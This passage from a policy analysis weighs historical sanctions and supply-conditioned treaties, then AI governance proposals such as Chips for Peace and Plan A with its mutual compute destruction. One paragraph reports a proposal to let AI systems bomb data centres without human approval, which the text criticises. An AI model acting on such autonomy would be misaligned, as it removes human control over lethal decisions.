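Great powers have unusually strong expectations of conflict with each other, because no other state could threaten them as much. The United States and China expect to be at odds for decades over Taiwan, trade and technology. An AI dispute makes the problem worse by raising k, because a government that gives up a powerful model loses both face and something that might be useful in the next crisis.

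Drezner's argument applies less strongly to a rule that both sides have already accepted, because returning to a signed agreement is less of a surrender than yielding to a new demand, particularly if the accuser is under the same inspections. The parties could reduce k further by letting a violator correct a breach in private before anyone announces it, but they can do little about f.

### The grain embargo of 1980

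The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Jimmy Carter responded on 4 January 1980 by cancelling the sale of 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviets, but he still allowed the 8 million tonnes a year that the United States had promised in a 1975 agreement. Each side depended on the trade. The Soviet Union needed imported grain to feed its livestock after a poor harvest, and American farmers had come to rely on Soviet orders.

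Canada, Australia and the European Community agreed not to replace the embargoed American grain. Argentina refused. It sold the Soviet Union much more grain than before, at a higher price, and some of Argentina's usual customers bought American grain instead. The Soviet Union imported roughly 30 million tonnes in the year to mid-1980, less than it had planned but more than in any earlier year. The embargo changed who sold grain to whom more than it reduced the Soviet Union's supply.

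The cost at home was harder to redirect. The US government took over many of the exporters' cancelled contracts to support prices, but farmers still blamed the embargo for their troubles, and Reagan promised during his 1980 campaign to end it, which he did in April 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. Hufbauer and colleagues describe sanctions as an unfair tax on the few industries that lose their sales, and credit the grain embargo with drawing attention to this. In 1985 Congress put a time limit on agricultural embargoes, so the episode also made the next threat of this kind less believable.

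Argentina could replace American grain in 1980 because its wheat was much the same as American wheat, and the world has many wheat farmers. If the Dutch and South Korean governments joined an American cut-off of ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory, no outside country could replace these goods for now, and China would have far fewer alternatives than the Soviet Union had in 1980.

The comparison suggests that a Chinese ban on selling rare earths to the United States alone would be less effective. Japanese or European companies that still received Chinese magnets could resell them to American factories or use them in motors sold to those factories. China can reduce this trade by restricting sales to every country, as it did in April 2025, but that also hurts buyers who have nothing to do with the dispute.

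### Russian gas and the war in Ukraine

Pipeline gas is much harder to redirect than grain. Soviet gas began to reach West Germany in 1973, partly in exchange for German steel pipe, and the trade continued through the rest of the Cold War. Later German governments defended it partly by arguing that Russia would have a reason to keep the peace if it relied on income from Europe. By 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports, and Europe bought about three quarters of Russia's gas exports. The Siberian fields that supplied Europe had no pipeline to China, so neither side could replace the other quickly.

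Russia nevertheless launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Western governments had threatened heavy sanctions beforehand, and two days before the invasion Germany had halted approval of Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline that had not yet delivered gas. After the invasion, Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves and disconnected several Russian banks from SWIFT. But the European Union still allowed payments for energy and kept buying Russian gas.

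In April 2022 Russia stopped gas deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to accept a new system of payment in roubles. Bhattathiripad and Veetil calculate that Russia was the stronger side in that dispute, but only because it had singled out two smaller members of the coalition opposing it. In June it began reducing the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main direct pipeline to Germany, and by early September it had stopped the flow altogether. Explosions later that month put the pipeline out of use.

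Europe and Russia both lost heavily. The European wholesale price of gas passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, up from about €20 in early 2021. Fertiliser and metal plants cut production, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and firms. Europe got through the winter by using less gas and buying liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere. Russia could not redirect most of the gas it had stopped sending to Europe, and its state gas company, Gazprom, reported a loss for 2023, its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

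The losses were still smaller than many people had feared. In March 2022, a group of economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann estimated that ending Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of its GDP. Some industrialists predicted a collapse, which did not happen. Bhattathiripad and Veetil used a model with 2022 trade data to estimate that a complete break in all trade would cost Germany 0.57% of its economic activity in the short run and Russia 0.95%. Those losses are fairly even by the standards of world trade. Russia's loss is also small to a leader who regards control of Ukraine as vital.

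Mutual dependence may even have encouraged the invasion, if President Vladimir Putin expected Europe to need Russian gas too much to respond strongly. Gazprom left its European storage sites unusually empty in 2021, which is consistent with preparing for a confrontation but doesn't prove it. Nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much Europe's dependence influenced the decision to invade.

Nuclear weapons and NATO explain the peace between Russia and its gas customers during the five decades before 2022 at least as well as the gas trade does. The trade may still have helped to prevent other conflicts, which would be an example of the selection effect. But Russia kept its gas sales after seizing Crimea in 2014, so by 2022 it had evidence that Europe would keep the trade separate from disputes over Ukraine.

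That separation limits what we can infer from the case about an AI agreement. No treaty made European gas purchases depend on Russia's respect for Ukraine's borders, whereas linkage would state the condition in advance. The invasion is therefore strong evidence against relying on trade alone to restrain a government, but weaker evidence against relying on an explicit threat. Yet Europe kept paying for Russian gas even after the largest invasion on the continent since 1945, so Moscow would have had good reason to doubt an earlier threat to stop.

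### From weak targets to equals

Most sanctions have been much more one-sided than either of these cases. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the sender's economy was more than ten times the size of the target's in 80% of cases and more than a hundred times in half of them. The sender had the smaller economy in only 16 cases.

Newer data show the same imbalance. The latest release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, published in 2025, lists 1,547 sanctions cases up to 2023. Bhattathiripad and Veetil took the cases that their trade tables covered, grouped them by target and starting year into 185 episodes, and calculated how much each side would have lost from a complete break in trade. The sender was the stronger side in 170 episodes. In the median episode, the target's proportional loss would have been about 94% of the two sides' combined total.

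In the same model, by contrast, a complete break between the United States and China would cost China 1.37% of its economic activity and the United States 0.56%, so China would bear about 71% of the combined loss. This gives the United States an advantage, but most senders in the database had a far bigger one.

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions still succeeded in about a third of cases when the sender's economy was less than ten times the size of the target's. Some of these successes came from the two World Wars. Others depended on control of something the target could not do without. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States forced Britain to back down by threatening to deny it credit while the pound was under pressure. In 1973, Arab oil producers gained leverage far beyond the size of their economies. In the 1990s, China got France to stop selling arms to Taiwan, although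 China's economy was only a third the size of France's.

These cases support the idea that a chokepoint can make up for a lack of economic size, so memory chips or magnets might help enforce an AI agreement. They are weaker evidence about rivals. Britain was an American ally, and France could stop selling arms to Taiwan without endangering itself. Neither had to give up anything it expected to need in a later conflict with the sender.

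Retaliation is another reason for caution about the recorded success rates. Bhattathiripad and Veetil compiled their own record of 45 decisions to restrict trade between 1998 and 2022, nine of which were retaliations. Six of the nine came from the weaker side, including China's against the United States in 2018, so being somewhat stronger did not protect a country from retaliation. A typical target in the sanctions data could do little harm in return to the country imposing the sanctions, so the success rates are almost no evidence of how long a government will keep up sanctions that also hurt its own factories.

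The target's type of government also matters. In data from Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions succeeded against 47% of democratic targets and 28% of autocratic ones. Part of that gap may come from friendlier relations between the sanctioning countries and the democracies, but it suggests that Chinese pressure on the United States could be more likely to work than American pressure on China. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections and can more easily shift the harm onto others.

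The overall success rate of a third is therefore much too optimistic for reversing a major violation by a great power. The 19% for antagonists is a better starting point, and the 4% that remains without military force is better still if neither side is willing to threaten war. All of these figures describe governments that were already defying a sender, so they do not measure how many great powers would keep an AI safety commitment because they feared a cut-off.

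## Treaties that made supply depend on compliance

Most of those governments faced a demand that the sender made after the dispute began. A few agreements have instead made access to a good depend on following a rule known in advance, as an AI agreement with trade penalties would. These agreements cover nuclear reactors and fuel, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, ingredients of chemical weapons, and Iran's nuclear programme.

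### Reactors and fuel in exchange for inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, only five members may have nuclear weapons, and the rest promise not to acquire them. Members may not sell uranium, plutonium or specialised nuclear equipment to any state outside the five unless the nuclear material involved is under *safeguards*. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a country's accounts of its nuclear material and inspects its sites. If the agency finds a violation, its board can report it to the Security Council, and suppliers can stop deliveries.

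Nuclear fuel suits this kind of bargain because reactors use it up. Operators of most power reactors replace about a third of the fuel every 12 to 18 months, so a country that loses its supplier has to start shutting reactors once its stored fuel runs out. A country can keep using the chips it has, though, after it loses its chip supplier.

South Korea and Taiwan both sought plutonium in the 1970s, when they doubted that the United States would keep protecting them. Both relied on foreign companies for power reactors and enriched fuel. South Korea had arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Canada held up a reactor sale until South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. The United States threatened to withhold a loan for another reactor and warned that its alliance with South Korea was at risk. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

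Taiwan took longer to give up. It promised Washington in 1976 that it would not extract plutonium, but in 1977 American officials, still suspicious, made it dismantle a laboratory by threatening to end nuclear cooperation. It tried again in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer in the programme who was spying for the CIA, fled to the United States, and within months Taiwan had shut down the research reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. The threat worked each time, but the United States had to repeat it, and in 1988 the decisive evidence came from a spy.

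India was harder to stop. It never joined the NPT, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that ran with American heavy water. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, so it didn't admit to breaking its promise. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The United States kept supplying fuel to two power reactors at Tarapur until a 1978 law required buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. After a long dispute, France took over the supply in 1982. India meanwhile learned to build reactors that ran on its own uranium, and it tested weapons in 1998.

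India's 1974 nuclear test led seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union and France, to agree on common export rules and form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group did not require inspections at every one of a buyer's nuclear sites until 1992, partly because some exporters feared losing business. In 2008 it exempted India from that rule because the United States wanted closer ties with India. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each type of equipment the group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. That should make a common rule on chips easier to police, though the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act show that even a few suppliers can disagree.

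### Which states the threat deterred

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. Miller dates this deterrent effect to the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible by writing it into law. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of Miller.

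The selection effect described earlier explains this. The threat deters leaders whose countries depend on the United States, and those who start a programme anyway have little to lose from sanctions. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found statistical evidence that states that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue the bomb once the sanctions policy was in place. The case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan add the exception that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions.

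The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, but resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistani help. It didn't cut off aid again until 1990, when Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could already build a bomb.

Miller's pattern may also arise because states that trade heavily with the United States often have its military protection too, and so have less need for a bomb. This is probably not the full explanation, since South Korea and Taiwan had American protection before the late 1970s and started programmes anyway. Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, an online forum on international security, found the emphasis on sanctions convincing. But when the United States threatened South Korea, South Korea could have lost the alliance too. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a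 threat to trade or fuel alone could have achieved, and China has no American protection to lose.

### The Montreal Protocol and its tipping point

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used CFCs. The protocol also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, and some products that contain them, with countries that have not joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market open to non-members, until staying out made little sense.

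The economist Scott Barrett has modelled this kind of tipping point. In a simple version, each country's cut in emissions costs it c and brings a benefit of b to every country, including itself. A country's trade in the controlled goods with each other country is worth t. If k of the other n − 1 countries have joined, the gain from joining as well is

b − c + tk − t(n − 1 − k)

A country that joins keeps its trade with the k members but loses its trade with the countries still outside. Suppose there are 21 countries, with b = 1, c = 5 and t = 0.5. If everyone joined, each country would gain 21 from the cuts and spend 5 on its own. But each would do even better by leaving the cuts to the others, unless it lost trade as a result.

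| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining, no trade ban | Gain from joining, with the trade ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −14 |
| 10 | −4 | −4 |
| 14 | −4 | 0 |
| 17 | −4 | +3 |
| 20 | −4 | +6 |

In the example, no country joins without a trade ban, but with one, a country wants to join once more than 14 others have. While fewer than ten others have joined, the ban makes joining even less attractive, because an early member loses trade with more countries than it keeps. The Montreal negotiators dealt with this problem by delaying the treaty's entry into force until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A similar clause in the example could delay the ban until 16 countries had ratified, so that no member would give up trade before joining was the better choice.

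One large country can prevent the tipping. Suppose that the large country is one of the 21 and stays out, and that each of the other 20 has trade worth T with it. Even when 19 of those 20 have joined, the last one gains only 5.5 − T by joining. It stays out too if trade with the large country is worth more than 11 times as much as trade with an ordinary partner. T stays small if the ban covers only a few goods, as the Montreal ban did.

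The threat also has to be believable, since members lose trade when they carry it out. Writing about the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban protected members' companies from competitors in countries without limits, and large chemical firms expected to sell the substitutes. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an Institute of Directors article that Barrett co-wrote, credits the success to growing pressure on outsiders and reports that a later amendment limiting other refrigerants has a similar trade measure. Because the money and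 the cheap substitutes arrived at about the same time, it is hard to say how much the trade ban contributed.

The ban penalized countries for staying out of the treaty, and the best-known suspected breach by a member ended without its use. In 2018 American scientists found more CFC-11, a banned chemical, in the atmosphere than known sources could explain. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using the chemical illegally. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect the problem from outside China because CFCs drift around the world, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Stopping the foam makers was also in Beijing's interest, whereas a government that has ordered a forbidden run stands to gain from it.

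### Chemicals that members sell only to each other

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. It divides controlled chemicals into three lists according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Members may trade chemicals on the first list, mostly weapons agents and their immediate ingredients, only with other members. Since 2000 the same rule has applied to the second list, which includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and ink. Buyers outside the convention must provide a certificate of use for chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit factories that members have declared.

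These limits helped persuade the United States to join. In 1997 the American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. So conditional supply can influence even a great power, at least when its own companies stand to lose money and it has already decided to give up the weapons.

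Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only states that have not joined. For the first three, military considerations probably outweigh the inconvenience of buying some chemicals elsewhere or making them at home. The trade limits also do little to restrain a member that cheats. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up a large declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks. Chlorine is on none of the three lists because water treatment plants need it. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights.

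### Snapback against Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, gave Iran relief from sanctions on oil, banking and other trade in exchange for limits on uranium enrichment. IAEA inspectors checked that Iran kept to the limits. Russia or China could have vetoed new UN sanctions if Iran broke the limits, so the negotiators designed a "snapback" procedure under which the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

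The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) gives the full procedure for restoring sanctions. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief, and its president had to propose one if nobody else did. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. Since a Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto, any one permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it.

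The 30 days were short compared with the time Iran would have needed to produce enough material for a bomb. American officials said the deal's limits would keep that time to at least a year, up from two or three months. The weakness was that the other powers could use the penalty only once. Iran had warned that it would stop keeping its commitments if the sanctions returned, and the resolution recorded that warning.

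Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, while the IAEA was still finding that Iran complied. From July 2019, Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. Snapback had protected the other powers against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no similar protection against an American withdrawal. Another reviewer for ISSF saw the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to abandon the other party's commitments. Miller (2019) argued that sanctions would be more useful if relief were prompt and meaningful, but such relief is difficult to arrange. When the United States granted Iran a 60-day reprieve in June 2026, Shalal and Gardner (2026) reported that unwinding more than four decades of restrictions could take years.

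In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the remaining parties and the Council's president replied that it had no right to, and the UN secretary-general declined to act. Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, but they did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. By then Iran held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025), and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

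The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the resolution received four votes for and nine against on 19 September 2025, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief lost by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits.

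Russia and China rejected the result. Together with Iran, they told the Council that the three European governments had no standing to trigger snapback and that the resolution had expired. The experts who should have monitored the restored sanctions never started work, because the Council could appoint them only by consensus. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the two countries vetoed an extension of the monitoring mandate on 17 September 2026. By October, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026), the United States was seeking a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions.

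The restored sanctions did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russian and Chinese opposition makes action unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November the agency told its board that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The sanctions can't be the only cause of this, since Iran shut the inspectors out after the bombing, three months before the sanctions returned.

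A new war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026. The UN sanctions do not ban Iran's oil exports, but an American naval blockade reduced the oil on offer to Chinese buyers that summer (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*). The blockade was still in place on 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

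### Which conditions hold between the United States and China

Four conditions help explain these results: whether the target could replace what it lost, whether the suppliers acted together, whether a breach was easy to define, and whether the target was weaker than the suppliers.

| Case | Could the target replace the loss? | Were the suppliers united? | Was a breach easy to define? | Was the target weaker? | Result |
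|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | Not quickly | Yes, under American pressure | Mostly | Yes | Both gave up their programmes, Taiwan after several attempts |
| India after 1974 | Yes, over time | No | No | Yes | India kept its programme |
| Montreal Protocol | Not the members' markets | Yes | Yes | Usually | Every country joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Often | Largely | Yes, for listed chemicals | Usually | Nearly every country joined, but Syria cheated |
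| Iran deal | Partly, through China | Until 2018 | Yes | Yes | Iran complied until 2019 |

The United States and China meet the first condition for now. China cannot yet replace Dutch lithography machines or enough foreign memory chips, and the United States cannot yet replace Chinese heavy rare earths. But India managed to build substitutes, and both countries have far more money and engineers for doing so than India had in 1974.

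Keeping suppliers united is mainly a problem for the United States, because China can restrict rare earths without asking anyone. A snapback could help. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agreed in advance to stop sales if inspectors found a violation, they would not need to make a new decision during a crisis. However, Russia and China have shown since 2025 that a government can deny that a snapback is valid. The Dutch could do the same if they doubted the inspectors' evidence, and ASML would have a commercial reason to encourage them.

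A cap on AI training would be as easy to define as the Iran deal's limit of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It would be much harder to check, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but a data centre's finished operations leave no material to weigh. A promise to keep humans in control of military decisions is not even clearly defined, and a government can exploit a vague promise, as India did when it called its nuclear explosion "peaceful".

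The last condition clearly fails. South Korea, Taiwan and Iran could not threaten American factories in return, but the United States and China are each too strong for the other to treat this way. Barrett's tipping point doesn't help much either, because it depends on a growing number of members. With only two countries, the gain from joining after the other has joined is b − c + t. If costs and benefits are the same as before, trade in the controlled goods would have to be worth at least 4 to each country, eight times its value per partner in the example.

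The nuclear precedent is a better model for using supply to restrain other countries than for using it to restrain the two leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union made their own reactor fuel and never used it to restrain each other. They cooperated in denying it to other states that refused inspections, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. If Washington and Beijing agreed on AI safety rules, they could likewise supply chips, servers and rare earths only to countries that followed them. Most other countries could not replace either supplier, and with both powers inside the agreement, no large outsider would be left to keep those countries from tipping toward compliance.

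## Proposed designs for AI agreements

Most proposals for enforcing AI rules through supply copy the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspections in exchange for supplies. These designs are one-sided because members can deny chips to outsiders, who have little to deny in return. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is two-sided because the United States and China could each shut down computing power that belongs to the other.

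### Chips for members only

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would hold their own AI developers to common safety standards and share the benefits of AI with poorer members. They would also keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models from non-members. A central body would issue the standards, and its inspectors and the other members would check whether each state applied them. A state that failed to apply them could be expelled, and would then lose access to frontier AI hardware and software.

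Sharing benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join, but it can weaken the penalty for breaking the agreement. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect its share of chips and model weights and then break its promises. O'Keefe also lists subsidised access to models and reserved computing capacity as possible benefits. These would be safer because an expelled member could not keep them.

A year earlier, Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. Participating countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from any jurisdiction without a certificate, and could refuse to sell it AI hardware. The import ban would give them some leverage even over a state that made all its own chips, since that state would still want foreign customers. But if factories everywhere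 use AI to design products and plan production, the ban would block nearly all trade with the uncertified country, and governments would hesitate to impose that on a large economy. Customs officers also can't tell from a finished car whether an unsafe model was used to design it.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement ties the certificate to chips alone. An International AI Agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Belfield would build the system in stages, starting with a registry of chip identifiers, then adding random audits and later security features on the chips themselves. Governments could similarly bar a company at home from gathering large numbers of advanced chips until it accepted oversight. This domestic rule would restrain a reckless company but not a government that had decided to cheat.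 Belfield also assumes that AI progress will keep requiring more computing power, and concedes that the case for the agreement would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed that.

The nonprofit MIRI went much further in a November 2025 draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted work towards superintelligence until someone could show how to build it safely. Members could keep using today's AI, but they could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. All but the smallest groups of AI chips would have to be kept at monitored sites.

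A treaty like this has good reason to be stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. A chip sold abroad adds only one chip to the buyer's stock, and the seller knows its serial number. Members could allow the sale if the buyer put the chip in a monitored data centre. But a lithography machine can help make chips for decades, and foreign suppliers would have no record of how many.

One-sided designs cannot easily punish a violation by the United States. American companies design most of the chips, so other countries can hardly cut off its access to them, and allies that rely on American military protection would be reluctant to withhold the parts they control. O'Keefe counts on influential members such as the United States to correct lapses by others, and admits that governments may be lenient with their own leading companies. MIRI's draft at least includes China as a second leading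 member, which also removes the supplier that an expelled country would most likely turn to. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and observes that China is trying to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds while outside the club, it can sell chips to anyone the club refuses to supply.

### Plan A: each side holds the other's off switch

The AI Futures Project announced its *Plan A* in *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under the plan, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to deliver only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. New and existing chips would go to data centres that the other side could inspect. Developers would have to publish their research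 as they did it, so that rival companies and foreign governments could quickly spot a dangerous experiment.

The plan lets countries keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed, they would all have far more computing power for a race than before. To address this danger, the project proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began.

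In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo described two ways to give the United States and China leverage over each other's AI chips. New American chips could need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips a code from the United States. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, each within easy reach of the rival's troops. Kokotajlo expects that staff facing capture would destroy their own chips, and thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington. The plan recommends using both methods because hackers might defeat the codes.

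Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already described a related deterrent, *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which states answer a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging its projects. Their version relies on sabotage being relatively easy. Under *Plan A*, the two powers would make their new data centres easier to disable, so that an attack would be quick and kill few people.

Friedman objects that the plan assumes Washington would direct private industry as firmly as Beijing does, and that Beijing would open itself to audits as American institutions do. Moving the newest American data centres to Mongolia would certainly require more control over Nvidia's customers than any recent US administration has had.

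### Computing power as a hostage

Withholding the codes would directly stop a forbidden training run, unlike halting mineral exports. It would also work on chips that a buyer has already installed, which an ordinary chip embargo can't do.

How quickly a cutoff takes effect depends on how long each code lasts. With 30-day codes, a chip could run for up to 30 days after the rival stopped sending them. One-day codes would shorten the delay to at most a day, but then a broken connection or a clerical error could halt a country's AI services within a day.

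A code also has an advantage over a data centre in Mongolia because the rival can resume sending it. A government could halt the suspect chips for a week while inspectors visited, then restart them if the inspectors found nothing. But each side would have to trust that the other could not misuse the code, which would be hard for Beijing given its suspicions about Nvidia's H20.

Leverage from minerals fades as the target finds other suppliers, whereas leverage from holding computing power hostage grows with every new data centre. The growth is not equal on both sides, though. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, gives the plan's projected shares of world computing power in 2040 as 35% for the United States and 20% for China. Each country would keep a reserve, about as large as its stock before the deal, that the other side could not destroy. The United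 States would hold 80% of these reserves and China 8%. If both sides destroyed everything they could, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

China would therefore have a strong reason not to go first. A different critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, raises the opposite possibility: Beijing could gain from a round of mutual destruction because China's economy might depend less on AI chips than America's. Both could be true, since the first argument concerns the balance in a later AI race and the second concerns the immediate economic damage. Either way, the hostages would be worth more to one government than to the other, and their relative value would change as AI spread.

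### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Davidson's main objection is that the comparison with nuclear deterrence reveals a problem with the plan. Nuclear powers avoid striking first because they expect retaliation. Under *Plan A*, a government punishes a violation by striking first, so the same fear would discourage governments from punishing violations. A trade cut-off has this weakness too when the target can cut off trade in return, but the losses from a strike and retaliation would be far greater. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the violator from soon rebuilding, and Davidson thinks that by the 2030s this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

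The extra computing power would also shorten the time for a decision. According to Davidson, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway burst of research by AI systems, about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of M since the deal began, the speed-up is

5^(log₁₀ M)

Davidson puts M at about 100 by 2033 and 10,000 by 2040, which gives speed-ups of 25 and 625. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040, so even a quick inspection could come too late.

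Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy. It would also contradict the promise of human involvement in military operations that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

Kokotajlo replies that the losses are deliberate. If governments could wipe out each other's computing power with little loss to themselves, they would do it over a tariff, so destruction should be worthwhile only against something even worse. For lesser disputes, Kokotajlo would leave governments their usual tools, such as tariffs and export controls. Kokotajlo accepts that a country might build superintelligence anyway, betting that the others would not act, but argues that the world would by then have had years of slower and more open development.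 That is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but it means that the threat deters only projects that frighten a rival enough, while Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will misjudge the risk of something dangerous and approve it.

Davidson leans towards capping data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. This would leave a longer response window, and inspectors can count factories. Kokotajlo calls it a very reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that safer kinds of AI may need more computing power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and dismantle the chip factories and the most advanced lithography machines, so that a new race would take ten to twenty years to get going. The reply was that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if everyone else had given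 up their chips.

### The price of other countries' help

*Plan A* gives other countries little formal say. Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and describes the chip-making countries among them as client states on very short leashes. The Dutch rejection of the MATCH Act and TSMC's work for Huawei don't support that description. Joint control of new chips would depend on governments and companies that can delay, refuse or ask for payment.

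Host countries would have a different kind of power, because the data centres would be on their territory. Kokotajlo acknowledges that a host could destroy them too, and sees this as a reason for countries to volunteer. A host such as Mongolia might ask to own some of the data centres or to see what happens inside them. If Canada refused, another country could take its place.

thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada as "a soft target for the US". The blog's author replies that this isn't an especially hard part of the problem as long as the economics work. A reader of the plan's announcement doubted that Mongolia could power the American data centres, since its grid has a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts. The answer was to build new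 power stations as well.

These replies address the price of hosting but not the pressure a powerful neighbour could put on the host. Canada depends so heavily on American trade that the United States could push it to obstruct Chinese data centres without proving any violation. China has similar leverage over Mongolia, which sells it most of its exports. Both countries suit the plan because a neighbour could easily seize the data centres they host, but this also means that neither could protect them from a neighbour acting in bad faith.

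More countries with advanced AI would complicate the threat further. Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go if Europe caught up. If some were within reach of China and the rest within reach of the United States, neither country could destroy all of them by itself. The United States would have to trust China to destroy those within its reach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

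### A procedure from alarm to restoration

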